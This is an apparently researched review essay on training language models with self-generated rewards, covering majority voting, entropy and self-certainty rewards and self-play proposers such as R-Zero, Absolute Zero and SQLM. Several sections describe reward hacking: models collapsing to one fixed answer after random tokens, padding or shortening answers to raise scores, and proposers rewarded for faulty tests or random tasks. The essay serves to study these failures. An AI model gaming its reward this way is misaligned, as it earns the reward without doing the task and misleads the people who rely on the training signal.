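Take a single prompt and let $\pi_k$ be the policy after $k$ updates. He and colleagues model the next update as a compromise between earning reward and staying close to $\pi_k$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k)$$

This problem has an exact solution. Reweight the current policy to get

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_k(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

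where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The objective then equals $\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. A KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi^*$.

Under a majority vote, $R$ is 1 for rollouts that end in the majority answer and 0 for the rest. The update therefore multiplies the probability of every majority rollout by $e^{1/\beta}$ and then rescales. If $p_k$ is the total probability of the majority answer,

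$$\frac{p_{k+1}}{1-p_{k+1}} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}$$

Each full step multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor, which is about 2.72 when $\beta = 1$. At that value, a majority answer that starts with probability 0.40 rises to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93.

This formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct. Suppose the answer at 0.40 is wrong and the right one starts at 0.35. The same three steps lower the right answer's probability to 0.21, 0.10 and 0.04. If the right answer had started at 0.40 and the wrong one at 0.35, the same steps would have favored the right answer.

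$\beta$ in this derivation is better read as a measure of step size than as a chosen setting, because He and colleagues ran most of their experiments without any KL penalty. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same reweighting for natural policy gradient, which limits each step by how much it changes the output distribution. There the learning rate takes the place of $1/\beta$, so a small $\beta$ corresponds to a large step.

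### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers repeated updates and assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its probability rises at every step. He et al. conclude that this probability converges to 1, so the policy ends up giving only the initial majority answer.

The second assumption is too weak as the main text states it. A probability that goes 0.40, 0.45, 0.475, 0.4875 and so on rises at every step and never passes 0.50. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger condition, that each update covers at least some fixed fraction $\eta_{\min}$ of the distance to the optimum. One inequality in that proof also points the wrong way, but the repair is short. Since $p_k$ only rises, each update multiplies the remaining gap $1 - p_k$ by at most

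$$1 - \eta_{\min}\,\frac{(\alpha - 1)\,p_0}{1 + (\alpha - 1)\,p_0}, \qquad \alpha = e^{1/\beta}$$

which is below 1. With $\beta = 1$, a start of 0.40 and updates that go a tenth of the way, the gap shrinks by at least 4% per step. The limit therefore follows. The rate given in the theorem, $e^{-1/\beta}$, holds only if every update goes the whole way, and then only near the end.

The assumption that the majority answer stays the same is harder to accept. He et al. argue that an answer whose share keeps rising must stay in front. That is guaranteed only when its share is above one half. Below that, an answer can rise from 40% to 42% while a rival rises from 35% to 50%. The exact update can't cause this, because it shrinks all the rivals by the same factor. A neural network can, because updates on other prompts also change its answers to this one. Sampling can also put a rival ahead. With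 eight rollouts, an answer at 40% loses the vote outright to a rival at 35% in about 36% of groups.

To check the assumption, He and colleagues trained on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts each. The leading answers started at 7% to 15%, never lost their lead, and reached at least 98.5% within 50 steps. This confirms the theorem under favorable conditions, since no other problems could interfere and the vote had little sampling error with 1,024 rollouts.

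#### A fixed reference

The derivation penalises distance from the current policy, which changes with each update. Many real training runs instead penalise distance from the starting model. That reference point stays fixed, so the majority answer settles where its odds are $e^{1/\beta}$ times their original value. With $\beta = 1$, the answer that began at a probability of 0.40 would stop at 0.64.

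In practice the coefficient is far too small for this to matter. Moving all the probability onto an answer that started with probability $p_0$ produces a KL divergence of $\ln(1/p_0)$, or 0.92 for a start of 0.40. At $\beta = 0.005$, the value Zhang and colleagues used, the penalty lowers the objective by about 0.005, while the reward rises by 0.60. Even for an answer that the starting model gave once in a million attempts, the penalty would be only 0.07. Holding the answer's probability at 0.90 would require a $\beta$ of about 0.38. This fits the result from He and colleagues, where adding a penalty of 0.005 to majority voting delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps.

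#### The predicted end state

Applied to a whole training set, the theorem gives a milder forecast than its authors draw from it. Suppose the majority answer is right on half the problems, where it starts at 70%. On the other half a wrong answer leads with 20%, and the right answer has 15%. With $\beta = 1$, full steps give:

| Steps | Accuracy per attempt | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5% | 86% |
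| 1 | 48.8% | 81% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 71% |
| 3 | 50.5% | 61% |
| Limit | 50.0% | 50% |

Accuracy rises, dips very slightly and settles at 50%, the share of problems on which the starting model's majority answer was right. Accuracy usually ends higher than it began, as it does here, because the majority answer tends to be right more often than a single attempt. But pass@8 falls, because the starting model could find the right answer to most of the harder problems within eight attempts and the trained model never does.

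Sharpening of this kind therefore eliminates a model's less common answers without lowering its average accuracy. If accuracy falls well below its starting level, the correct answer must have lost its majority on some problems, which the theorem's first assumption rules out.

### The rise and the fall

Accuracy does fall that far in real runs. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a majority-vote reward, using 32 rollouts per problem and a small KL penalty ($\beta = 0.001$). They used three training sets: 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 older AIME problems, and DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems. They tested each model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams and on AMC problems.

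On all three sets, the model's peak score was about twice its score before training. On MATH and the older AIME problems, it matched training on true answers. On DAPO, it peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the final score from training on true answers. It then got much worse, while training on true answers kept improving. Training on MATH led to a similar collapse when it ran for more than two passes over the data. The doubling is somewhat suspect because this model also improves under random rewards, but contamination does not explain the later collapse.

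When the model collapsed, held-out accuracy dropped while the majority-vote reward and the KL divergence from the starting model abruptly jumped. Shafayat and colleagues read the collapsed model's outputs and found that it wrote a string of essentially random tokens and finished with the same template answer almost regardless of the question.

Their explanation is that the reward is based on agreement between rollouts, so a model that gives one fixed answer to every problem earns the maximum. A model that gives a separate fixed answer for each problem earns the same reward, whether or not those answers are correct. Which policy training produces depends on which is easier to learn, and one answer for all problems is presumably easier than 17,000 separate ones.

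This differs from making the model's most common answer to each problem more likely. The random tokens also fit poorly with the idea that self-grading simply makes a model more certain. A majority vote counts only the final answer, so the text before it can become less predictable while the answer becomes fixed. Anyone watching for a steady decline in token entropy could miss this kind of collapse.

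As a remedy, Shafayat and colleagues propose early stopping, which means testing the model regularly on a small set of problems with known answers and keeping the version that scores highest. This preserves the gain, but the model can't keep improving.

He et al. found the same rise and fall with a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and with other intrinsic rewards. Even when they combined the most stable settings, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or four passes over DAPO. They count a run as collapsed when *reward accuracy*, the share of rollouts on which the majority-vote reward matches the true reward, drops below 1%. It can fall that low only if a model's rollouts on each problem almost all agree and the shared answer is almost always wrong. Sharpening could not produce this result if the starting model's majority answer was right on even a few per cent of the problems, because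 the model would end up unanimous and right on those.

He and colleagues write that amplification turns from helpful to harmful at this collapse step, and that the theorem explains this turning point. For a single problem, though, the theorem has no turning point. More plausibly, the model first becomes more consistent on each problem and later finds one answer that works for all of them.

In another test, they collected one batch of rollouts on 1,024 problems, kept the rewards fixed, and made 1,024 updates from that batch alone. The majority-vote reward reached 1.0, and accuracy on all three competition sets fell to zero. Fixed votes can therefore also destroy a model's accuracy, at least when the model has been updated many times since it generated the answers.

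### How each reward fails

The other intrinsic rewards also give bad answers high scores, each in a different way that mostly follows from its formula. He et al. compared five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, tuning each separately.

Answers became very short when the reward was the probability of the whole answer. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 20-token answer gets a reward of 0.12 and a 100-token answer gets 0.00003, so skipping 80 tokens of reasoning raises the reward several thousandfold. He et al. expect that dividing by length would reduce this bias.

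The two entropy-based rewards do divide by length, and both led to repetition instead. One is the negative average entropy per token. The other, which He and colleagues call trajectory-level entropy, is the average log-probability of the sampled tokens:

$$R_{\text{traj}}(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

If a 200-token answer has an average log-probability of −0.30, padding it with 200 repeated tokens that the model predicts with 99% confidence raises the average to about −0.16. But the padding makes the whole answer about seven times less likely, since each added token multiplies the answer's probability by 0.99.

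This example also shows a gap in the general theory. He and colleagues sketch a proof that extends their theorem beyond voting to rewards that always increase with an answer's probability. They include trajectory-level entropy in that group, but under that reward the padded answer earns more despite being less probable. They say the sketch does not cover self-certainty. Their abstract states that all intrinsic methods converge toward sharpening, but they have proved this only for voting, and it remains a conjecture for most other rewards.

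Zhang and colleagues argue that self-certainty and both entropy rewards lower the policy's entropy. Their proofs for self-certainty and trajectory-level entropy assume a separate parameter for every possible output, which no language model has. The self-certainty proof also assumes that training follows the gradient of the reward itself, a term that GRPO leaves out. In their experiments, however, entropy did fall steadily under all three rewards.

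Majority voting and self-certainty degraded most slowly in He and colleagues' comparison, and neither collapsed within one pass over the data, about 270 steps. Voting checks only the final answer, so short or repetitive text earns nothing extra. For self-certainty, He and colleagues suggest that comparing each prediction with a uniform distribution puts less pressure on the model than maximising probability directly. Self-certainty may only delay the decline, since other groups saw clear losses when they ran it for longer or on other models.

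### What the early gains consist of

Zhang and colleagues trained several small Qwen models on the 7,500 MATH training problems, with eight rollouts per problem. The table gives the percentage of MATH-500 problems solved.

| Model | Start | Self-certainty, step 20 | Self-certainty, step 80 | Token entropy, step 20 | Token entropy, step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 58.3 | 45.4 | 54.0 | collapsed |
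| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7 | 62.1 | 53.2 | 72.0 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 72.2 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.2 | 63.0 | 67.0 | 66.8 | 67.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 62.1 | 49.6 | 61.9 | collapsed |

The paper's abstract describes early gains followed by a decline to below the starting model. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B followed this pattern under the self-certainty reward. Qwen3-4B also ended below its starting score under self-certainty, but it had no early gain on this test. The pattern didn't hold for the mathematics model, which kept its gains under both rewards, or for Qwen3-4B under the entropy reward, which was still almost 20 points above its starting score at step 80. These runs were too short to show whether those gains would have lasted.

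For Qwen2.5-3B under self-certainty, Zhang and colleagues separated the right answers from the right format. Before training, the model reached the right answer on 291 MATH-500 problems but put only 260 of those answers in the required box. After 20 steps it had 289 right answers, 288 of them in the box. The score rose by 28 problems while the number of problems the model could solve fell by two. By step 40 the right answers were down to 261. (The paper gives 235, but its own breakdown shows that the columns for right and wrong answers are swapped in that row.)

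So the early gain in this run was entirely in formatting, and it came partly from shorter answers. Zhang and colleagues tracked how often 14 words that mark a change of direction or a doubt, such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively", appeared in Qwen3-1.7B's answers. Their frequency fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 steps of self-certainty training.

One of their examples, from the same model under the token-entropy reward, shows why expressing less doubt helps at first and hurts later. The task is to find the remainder when a polynomial of degree ten is divided by $x^2 - 1$. Before training, the model found the right answer, $-13x + 3$, then used the rest of its token limit going back and forth over whether to write it as $3 - 13x$. After 40 steps, it solved the problem cleanly. After 80 steps, it set up a quicker method but added $5 + 7 - 12 - 8 - 5$ incorrectly, getting $-5$ instead of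 $-13$, and boxed the wrong answer without checking.

This would also explain why instruction tuning removes the benefit. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct already finished its answers properly, so it had little uncertainty left to remove, and its score fell from the start of training. Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by averaging the weights of the base and instruction-tuned models in different proportions. Blends with up to 15% of the tuned model improved under self-certainty training, while a blend with 20% barely improved. They attribute the difference to starting entropy, which was 0.49 for the 15% blend and 0.44 for the 20% blend. But this entropy gap is small, and blending also changes other properties of the model.

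### One problem at a time

All of this is consistent with self-grading never correcting a belief. To test that directly, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH-500 problems, one problem per run, for 100 epochs each, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. They tracked the model's *greedy* answer, the one it gives by picking the most probable token at every step.

In 22 of the 25 runs, training did not change whether the greedy answer was correct, and the model became more confident in that answer. In two runs the greedy answer went from wrong to right, and in one it went from right to wrong. The result depended on whether the rollout with the highest reward was usually correct. In the two runs that improved, it usually was, even though the greedy answer was wrong at the start. The greedy answer, which takes the most likely token at each step, can differ from the complete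 solution the model is most confident in, and training moves the greedy answer toward that solution. Even these two corrections therefore relied on an answer the model already rated highly.

The next experiment is harder to reconcile with the claim that self-grading only strengthens existing beliefs. He and colleagues picked six problems on which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong and trained the model on each one separately. As expected, training reinforced the wrong answers. But the model's greedy answers also became correct on two problems that it had been getting wrong and that none of the training runs had included.

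The two test problems were favourable choices because they had gone from wrong to right in the earlier runs, so the model's most confident solutions to them were already mostly correct. A general increase in confidence, whatever its source, could have been enough to make the model solve them. He et al. interpret the result as evidence that sharpening carries over from one problem to another and helps wherever confidence matches correctness.

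On that reading, the claim that self-grading only strengthens existing beliefs is true of the problem being trained on but has little bearing on other problems. The theorem considers one problem at a time and predicts that reinforcing a wrong answer makes things worse. These runs show that training can improve results on other problems even when every label is wrong, which fits Wilson and colleagues' finding that almost all of the change in a prompt's output comes from the rest of the batch.

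Two more results in He and colleagues' paper support the same conclusion. In one, they chose 32 problems on which a wrong answer held more than 40% of the votes. After 100 training steps, the majority answer was wrong on all 32, yet scores on AIME 2024 and AMC had gone up. In the other, single attempts after TTRL training were much more accurate than the starting model's majority answers, as on MATH-500. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the majority over 1,024 samples was right 50.8% of the time before training, and single attempts were right 68.1% of the time afterwards. The paper labels this test AIME 2024, but 68.1% is the figure that Zuo and colleagues reported for AMC.

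He et al. conclude from this comparison that TTRL lets the model solve a broader range of problems. This conclusion, which appears in the appendix, is surprising because the paper's main text describes training as amplification. The model may have seen these problems in pretraining, which weakens the result. But this possibility does not support the strict sharpening view, because retrieving a memorised answer that had not been winning the vote also changes the majority answer.

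Shared parameters seem to explain both outcomes that the theorem does not predict. Updates from one problem can correct the answer to another, and later updates can spread a single answer to all the problems.

### What the starting model contributes

Results depend heavily on the starting model, as we would expect if self-grading mostly works with what is already in the model. In He and colleagues' runs on DAPO, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost nearly all its reward accuracy by step 200, while a Qwen model trained on reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1 stayed above 80% throughout. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40. When seven models were trained under settings that speed up collapse, they collapsed between steps 14 and 195, and those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training on true answers.

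In He and colleagues' comparison, base models started with higher entropy than their fine-tuned versions and failed sooner, which conflicts somewhat with Zhang and colleagues' emphasis on entropy. Both findings could hold if high entropy leaves room for quick gains in format but does little to predict how long those gains last. Qwen3-1.7B-Base also outlasted the larger Qwen3-4B-Base. He and colleagues suggest that larger models fit noisy rewards faster. That possibility makes it harder to treat the step at which a model collapses as a pure measure of its knowledge.

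Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*. They trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. For each model, they kept only problems it solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts. A run with 1,024 of these problems and about 500 updates repeated each problem about 30 times. Rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Majority voting helped only the Qwen models specialised in mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science for a while, then collapsed as its policy converged on a single output.

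In the same study, Rahman and colleagues also trained models on true answers after replacing some of them with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, which is roughly what a mistaken majority vote would supply at the start. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with as many as 70% of the labels corrupted, so they could tolerate many wrong labels on those subjects as long as the labels didn't change. Llama models, and Qwen on graph puzzles, got worse at 50%. A policy that gives the same answer to every problem gets almost no reward from fixed labels, but full reward from a majority vote recomputed from its own outputs. The remaining 30% of true labels must have helped Qwen too, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of changing labels.

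Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between models to how quickly the training reward levels off. When trained on eight mathematics problems with true answers, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to come within 1% of its maximum reward and gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 over those steps. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which memorised the eight answers, took 55 steps and gained 10.8 points.

Llama was the faster model even though its answers were more varied. The models also differed in what the researchers call *faithfulness*, which is whether the written reasoning supports the final answer. A second language model judged this and found many Llama solutions in mathematics that reached the right answer without justifying it. A model whose reasoning doesn't support its final answers can raise its reward by changing only those answers.

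To see whether better reasoning would help, Rahman and colleagues trained copies of Llama-3.2-3B in different ways before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned some copies on 43,500 mathematics problems with full reasoning traces and others on the same problems with only the final solutions. They had first trained some of the copies on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. With majority voting as the reward, only the copies fine-tuned on reasoning traces improved substantially, and those also trained on the extra text improved most.

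The traces raised the faithfulness scores, as Rahman and colleagues had predicted, but they also made the model's solutions longer and changed their format, so the experiment can't establish that faithfulness made the difference. It does show that majority voting can fail or succeed on the same architecture depending on what the model learned beforehand. Here, that earlier learning came from verified solutions, the kind of outside supervision that self-grading was meant to replace.

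## The case for rewarding tasks of the right difficulty

In the experiments described so far, people wrote the problems and the model graded its own answers. A model can also write its own problems. Most systems that do this give the proposer a learnability reward for writing problems that the solver gets right only some of the time.

Long before language models, researchers used rewards of this kind to make simulated agents explore. They also found the main weakness early, which is that a task can stay difficult forever without the agent learning anything from it.

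### Curiosity and the noisy television

In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a form of artificial curiosity in which a network predicts what the agent will observe next and the agent earns a reward when the prediction is wrong. The agent therefore seeks out things the network cannot yet predict. Once the network has learned to predict what happens in a place, the reward there disappears and the agent moves on. The scheme fails when the agent encounters random noise, because the network never learns to predict it and the agent keeps earning rewards for observing it.

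Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) demonstrated the problem in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. Their agent had to find a goal in a simulated maze, with prediction error as an extra reward. They then put a television in the maze and let the agent change the channel. Each change could bring up an image the agent could not predict, and the agent took much longer to learn the way to the goal.

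In another 1991 paper, Schmidhuber had suggested solving this problem by rewarding the drop in prediction error instead of the error itself. This drop, usually called *learning progress*, stays near zero on pure noise, however large the error is. It is also near zero once the agent has mastered a skill.

But measuring learning progress takes many attempts. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task about half the time, and training raises that by five percentage points. Detecting this gain at two standard errors takes about 800 attempts before the training and 800 after. If each attempt is a long piece of mathematics, this requires a lot of computation for one task. Eight or ten attempts are enough for a rough estimate of the current success rate, which probably helps explain why so many later methods reward difficulty instead.

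### Teachers in simulated worlds

In asymmetric self-play, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in 2017, one copy of an agent (Alice) does something in the environment and a second copy (Bob) has to undo or repeat it. Alice's reward increases with how much longer Bob takes than she did, so she looks for tasks that are easy for her and hard for him. None of the tasks are impossible, because Alice has to do each one first. *Learning with AMIGO* (Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2020) points out that this also limits Alice to goals she can already reach, and that the environment has to be reversible or easy to reset.

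Their own method, AMIGo, uses a teacher network that only names goals and doesn't have to reach them. They tested it in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes. Each goal is a square of the grid that the student must change, for instance by stepping on it or opening a door there. Let $t^+$ be the number of steps the student takes, counted as 0 if it never gets there. The teacher's reward is

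$$r^T = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if } t^+ \geq t^* \\ -\beta & \text{if } t^+ < t^* \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. The teacher therefore loses if the goal was too quick or out of reach. The threshold $t^*$ goes up by one whenever the student succeeds ten times in a row in more than $t^*$ steps, so the goals have to get harder as the student improves. On some of the hardest MiniGrid tasks, AMIGo was the only method tested that ever obtained the environment's own reward. However, the teacher also earned a bonus when the student completed the real task, so difficulty was not its only guide.

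PAIRED, which Dennis, Jaques and colleagues proposed in 2020, removes the reward for designing impossible tasks. A designer network builds mazes for two agents and earns the difference between their scores. That difference estimates *regret*, the gap between what the best possible policy would earn and what the agent in training earns. If a maze has no solution, both agents score zero, so the designer earns nothing.

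Later methods dropped the second agent and estimated regret from the first agent's own record. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford and colleagues (2024) found that these estimates tracked the agent's success rate rather than its regret, so agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. Choosing levels by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate, worked better in their pass-or-fail environments. Language-model researchers have since adopted several rewards that are also highest at intermediate success rates.

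### Why one half

If an answer earns 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, the variance of the reward is $p(1-p)$, which is largest, at 0.25, when $p$ is 0.5. If eight rollouts all succeed or all fail, they leave no gradient. The probability of this is $p^8 + (1-p)^8$, which is 0.8% when $p$ is 0.5 and 66% when $p$ is 0.95 or 0.05.

The same expression appears in the gradient itself. Let $c$ be the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the correct answers and $w$ its average over the wrong ones. The policy-gradient identity gives $\nabla_\theta p = p\,c$. Since the probabilities of all answers must still sum to 1, $p\,c + (1-p)\,w = 0$, and therefore

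$$\nabla_\theta\, p = p(1-p)\,(c - w)$$

How fast the solver can improve on a problem depends on $p(1-p)$ and on how much the changes that favour correct answers differ from those that favour wrong ones. Learnability rewards measure only $p(1-p)$, and neither factor shows whether improving on this problem helps with any other.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, offer a different theoretical argument for one half. They cite a lower bound on the distance between the solver $S$ and an optimal policy $S^*$:

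$$D_{\text{KL}}(S \,\|\, S^*) \geq \frac{p(1-p)}{2\beta^2}$$

This is weaker support than it looks. If $S^*$ is the reweighted policy that He and colleagues use in their theorem, the exact distance is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(S \,\|\, S^*) = \ln\!\big(1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}\big) - \frac{p}{\beta}$$

The two expressions are close when $\beta$ is large. But with $p = 0.5$ and R-Zero's KL coefficient of $\beta = 0.01$, the exact distance is about 49, while the lower bound is 1,250. At that $\beta$, the exact distance is largest for problems the solver gets right about 1% of the time, so on this reading the theory supports choosing very hard problems. A large distance from the optimum also doesn't mean that a few training steps will cover much of it. The gradient argument is the better reason to choose problems of medium difficulty.

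### Three rewards for writing problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, a different group from the one behind Intuitor, train a single model as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes short Python programs with inputs, and running the programs supplies the answers. The solver then has to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct a program from examples. If $\bar r$ is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

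$$r_{\text{AZ}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This reward is highest for tasks that the solver fails on almost every attempt, although the paper refers to moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, one success earns the proposer 0.875 and four successes earn it 0.5. But very hard tasks often produce no successes, which earns the proposer nothing, so its average reward is highest when the solver's true success rate is about 26%.

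R-Zero does without Python and asks for mathematics problems in words. The proposer and solver start as copies of the same model but train separately. The solver answers each question ten times, and $\hat p$ is the share of its answers that match the most common one. The proposer earns

$$r_{\text{RZ}} = \max\!\Big(0,\; 1 - 2\,\big|\hat p - \tfrac12\big| - \frac{|C|}{B}\Big)$$

where $|C|$ is the number of questions in the batch that closely resemble this one, itself included, and $B$ is the batch size. After five training steps, the proposer writes 8,000 questions. R-Zero keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree, and the solver trains on them for 15 steps, with the majority answer as the label. Then the cycle starts again.

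Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models* (SQLM), use the simplest rule. If $n_{\text{maj}}$ of $N$ answers match the most common one,

$$r_{\text{SQ}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 1 < n_{\text{maj}} < N \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The proposer earns nothing if the answers are all the same or all different. (This rule comes from the paper's description of its experiments. The paper's formula sets the lower limit at 0, which has no effect because the most common answer always occurs at least once.) The solver trains on majority votes, and the only outside input is a prompt that names the topic.

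The table compares the first two rewards with $p(1-p)$, assuming that success means a truly correct answer. The Absolute Zero column gives the average reward over samples of eight attempts, and the R-Zero column leaves out the repetition penalty.

| True success rate | $p(1-p)$ | Groups of eight with no signal | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 66% | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 10% | 0.65 | 0.50 |
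| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 10% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 66% | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The papers on all three methods report gains. Absolute Zero raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's average score from 56.6 to 61.6 on three coding benchmarks and from 23.9 to 39.1 on six mathematics benchmarks, although it trained the model only on code. The combined average of 50.4 was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems. Llama-3.1-8B gained less, improving by 3.2 points, while ordinary training on human-selected problems improved it by 4.5.

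R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.9, according to the paper's main results table. (The abstract gives a smaller gain of 6.49 points, which matches the figures elsewhere in the paper.) R-Zero also seems to be useful preparation for ordinary training, since training on labelled problems after R-Zero gave a score 2.35 points higher than training on the labels alone.

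In SQLM, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct improved from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations. A coding version of the model improved from 32.0% to 39.1% on competition programming problems. For comparison, Chen and colleagues rewarded the solver only for using the right format, which raised the score on linear equations to 55.3%. That is more than two thirds of SQLM's gain on linear equations, without any information about which answers were right.

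Others have extended the approach to games and to agents, and *LongZero* (2026) applies it to reasoning over long texts.

### Hard problems that teach nothing

If a question's correct answer depends on a new coin flip each time, the solver succeeds half the time whatever it does, so $p(1-p)$ stays at 0.25. A learnable problem may start at the same value, but its value falls to about 0.05 by the time the solver gets it right 95% of the time. A proposer rewarded with $p(1-p)$ then gets about five times as much reward from the coin flip as from the problem the solver has learned. This is the same failure as the television in the maze. In the gradient formula, the first factor is at its maximum for the coin flip, but $c - w$ is zero because correct and wrong answers don't differ in any consistent way.

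Absolute Zero tries to exclude such tasks by running each program twice and rejecting it if the outputs differ. A program that returns a fair random bit would still pass half the time. R-Zero and SQLM can't check their mathematics questions by running them and, more seriously, they measure difficulty against the solver's own majority answer.

A solver that understands squares perfectly might answer the question "The square of x is 49. What is x?" with 7 in half its attempts and −7 in the other half. Before the repetition penalty, R-Zero gives the proposer the maximum reward of 1, as if the problem were at the edge of the solver's ability. If the solver instead gives the same wrong answer in half its attempts and the right answer in only a tenth, the proposer still gets the maximum reward, and the solver then trains on the wrong answer.

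Huang and colleagues address part of this problem by keeping only questions on which three to seven of ten answers agree. One reason is that very low agreement often means the question is unclear or the label unreliable. The filter seems to help, since without it the average on three general reasoning benchmarks fell from 31.2 to 26.7, barely above the untrained model's 26.3. But it can't remove the two cases above, because their agreement is exactly in the middle of the range.

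*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) proposes rewarding disagreement among several solvers instead of one solver's uncertainty. This might help with mistakes that only one solver makes, but several solvers could easily disagree on an ambiguous question too.

For programming, SQLM's proposer writes five unit tests along with each problem and earns a reward of 1 if the solver's program passes some of them but not all. This rule can reward faulty tests. A correct program earns the proposer nothing if all five tests are right, but if one test is wrong, the program passes only the other four and the proposer gets the full reward.

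#### Which skill, and how much variety

A success rate also doesn't show which skill a problem exercises. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) makes this objection for agents that use tools to answer questions about images. R-Zero's reward measures how uncertain the solver is, but a question that makes the solver uncertain may not require a tool.

In R-Zero and SQLM, the prompt sets the subject. For general reasoning, the choice of subject may matter less than expected. When Huang and colleagues stopped asking for mathematics and let the proposer write questions of any kind, the average score on the seven mathematics benchmarks went from 49.9 to 49.6 for the 4B model and from 53.7 to 54.3 for the 8B model. The choice probably matters more for narrow skills that a model wouldn't practise by accident.

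A more serious problem is that a difficulty reward does not require variety. It scores each question separately, so a proposer that has found one good question can keep earning the full reward by repeating it. Sundaram and colleagues also found that variety was a weak point of teachers trained on learnability. AMIGo had earlier faced the same risk and rewarded randomness in the teacher's choices.

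R-Zero uses a repetition penalty to discourage copied questions. It groups questions with similar wording, as measured by BLEU, a score for shared word sequences. If 32 of the 128 questions in a batch fall into one group, each receives a penalty of 0.25. Because BLEU only compares wording, the same mathematical problem with a new story around it could escape the penalty.

Without the penalty, R-Zero's mathematics average for the 4B model fell from 49.1 to 45.8. A solver trained on questions from an untrained proposer scored 45.0. On the general benchmarks, the two solvers scored 28.7 and 28.5 respectively. In these runs, a difficulty reward with no pressure for variety was hardly better than not training the proposer. Huang and colleagues didn't test the penalty without the difficulty reward, so we can't tell whether variety alone would have produced the gain.

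### What happened to R-Zero's labels

When the proposer writes harder questions, the solver's majority vote becomes less reliable. Huang and colleagues measured this by taking 200 questions from each of the first three cycles and treating GPT-4o's answers as correct. The majority vote's accuracy fell from 79% to 69% and then to 63%.

The questions probably got harder. The solver from the first cycle scored 59.0% on the first set and 47.0% on the third. But the original model scored 48.0%, 52.5% and 44.0% on the three sets, so for that model the second set was easier than the first. With 200 questions in each set, each of these figures has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The solver's progress also looks uneven. Between the original model and the third-cycle solver, accuracy rose by 13 points on the first set, 1 on the second and 6.5 on the third.

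A second check, with 500 questions and Google's Gemini as the judge, found lower label accuracy for the 4B model, which fell from 71.0% in the first cycle to 56.2%, 48.8% and 42.2% in the next three. When one model played both roles with shared weights, label accuracy was even lower, falling from 63.4% to 32.6% by the third cycle, and benchmark scores declined after the first cycle. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident on questions it wrote itself. In VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling*, Huang acknowledges that falling label quality is a fundamental problem for this kind of training and calls the work a proof of concept.

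Benchmark scores eventually fell as well:

| Model | Start | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 | Cycle 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

All three models stayed well above their starting scores, so this failure is much milder than the collapses under majority voting that He and colleagues reported. The runs were also short, at four cycles (60 solver steps).

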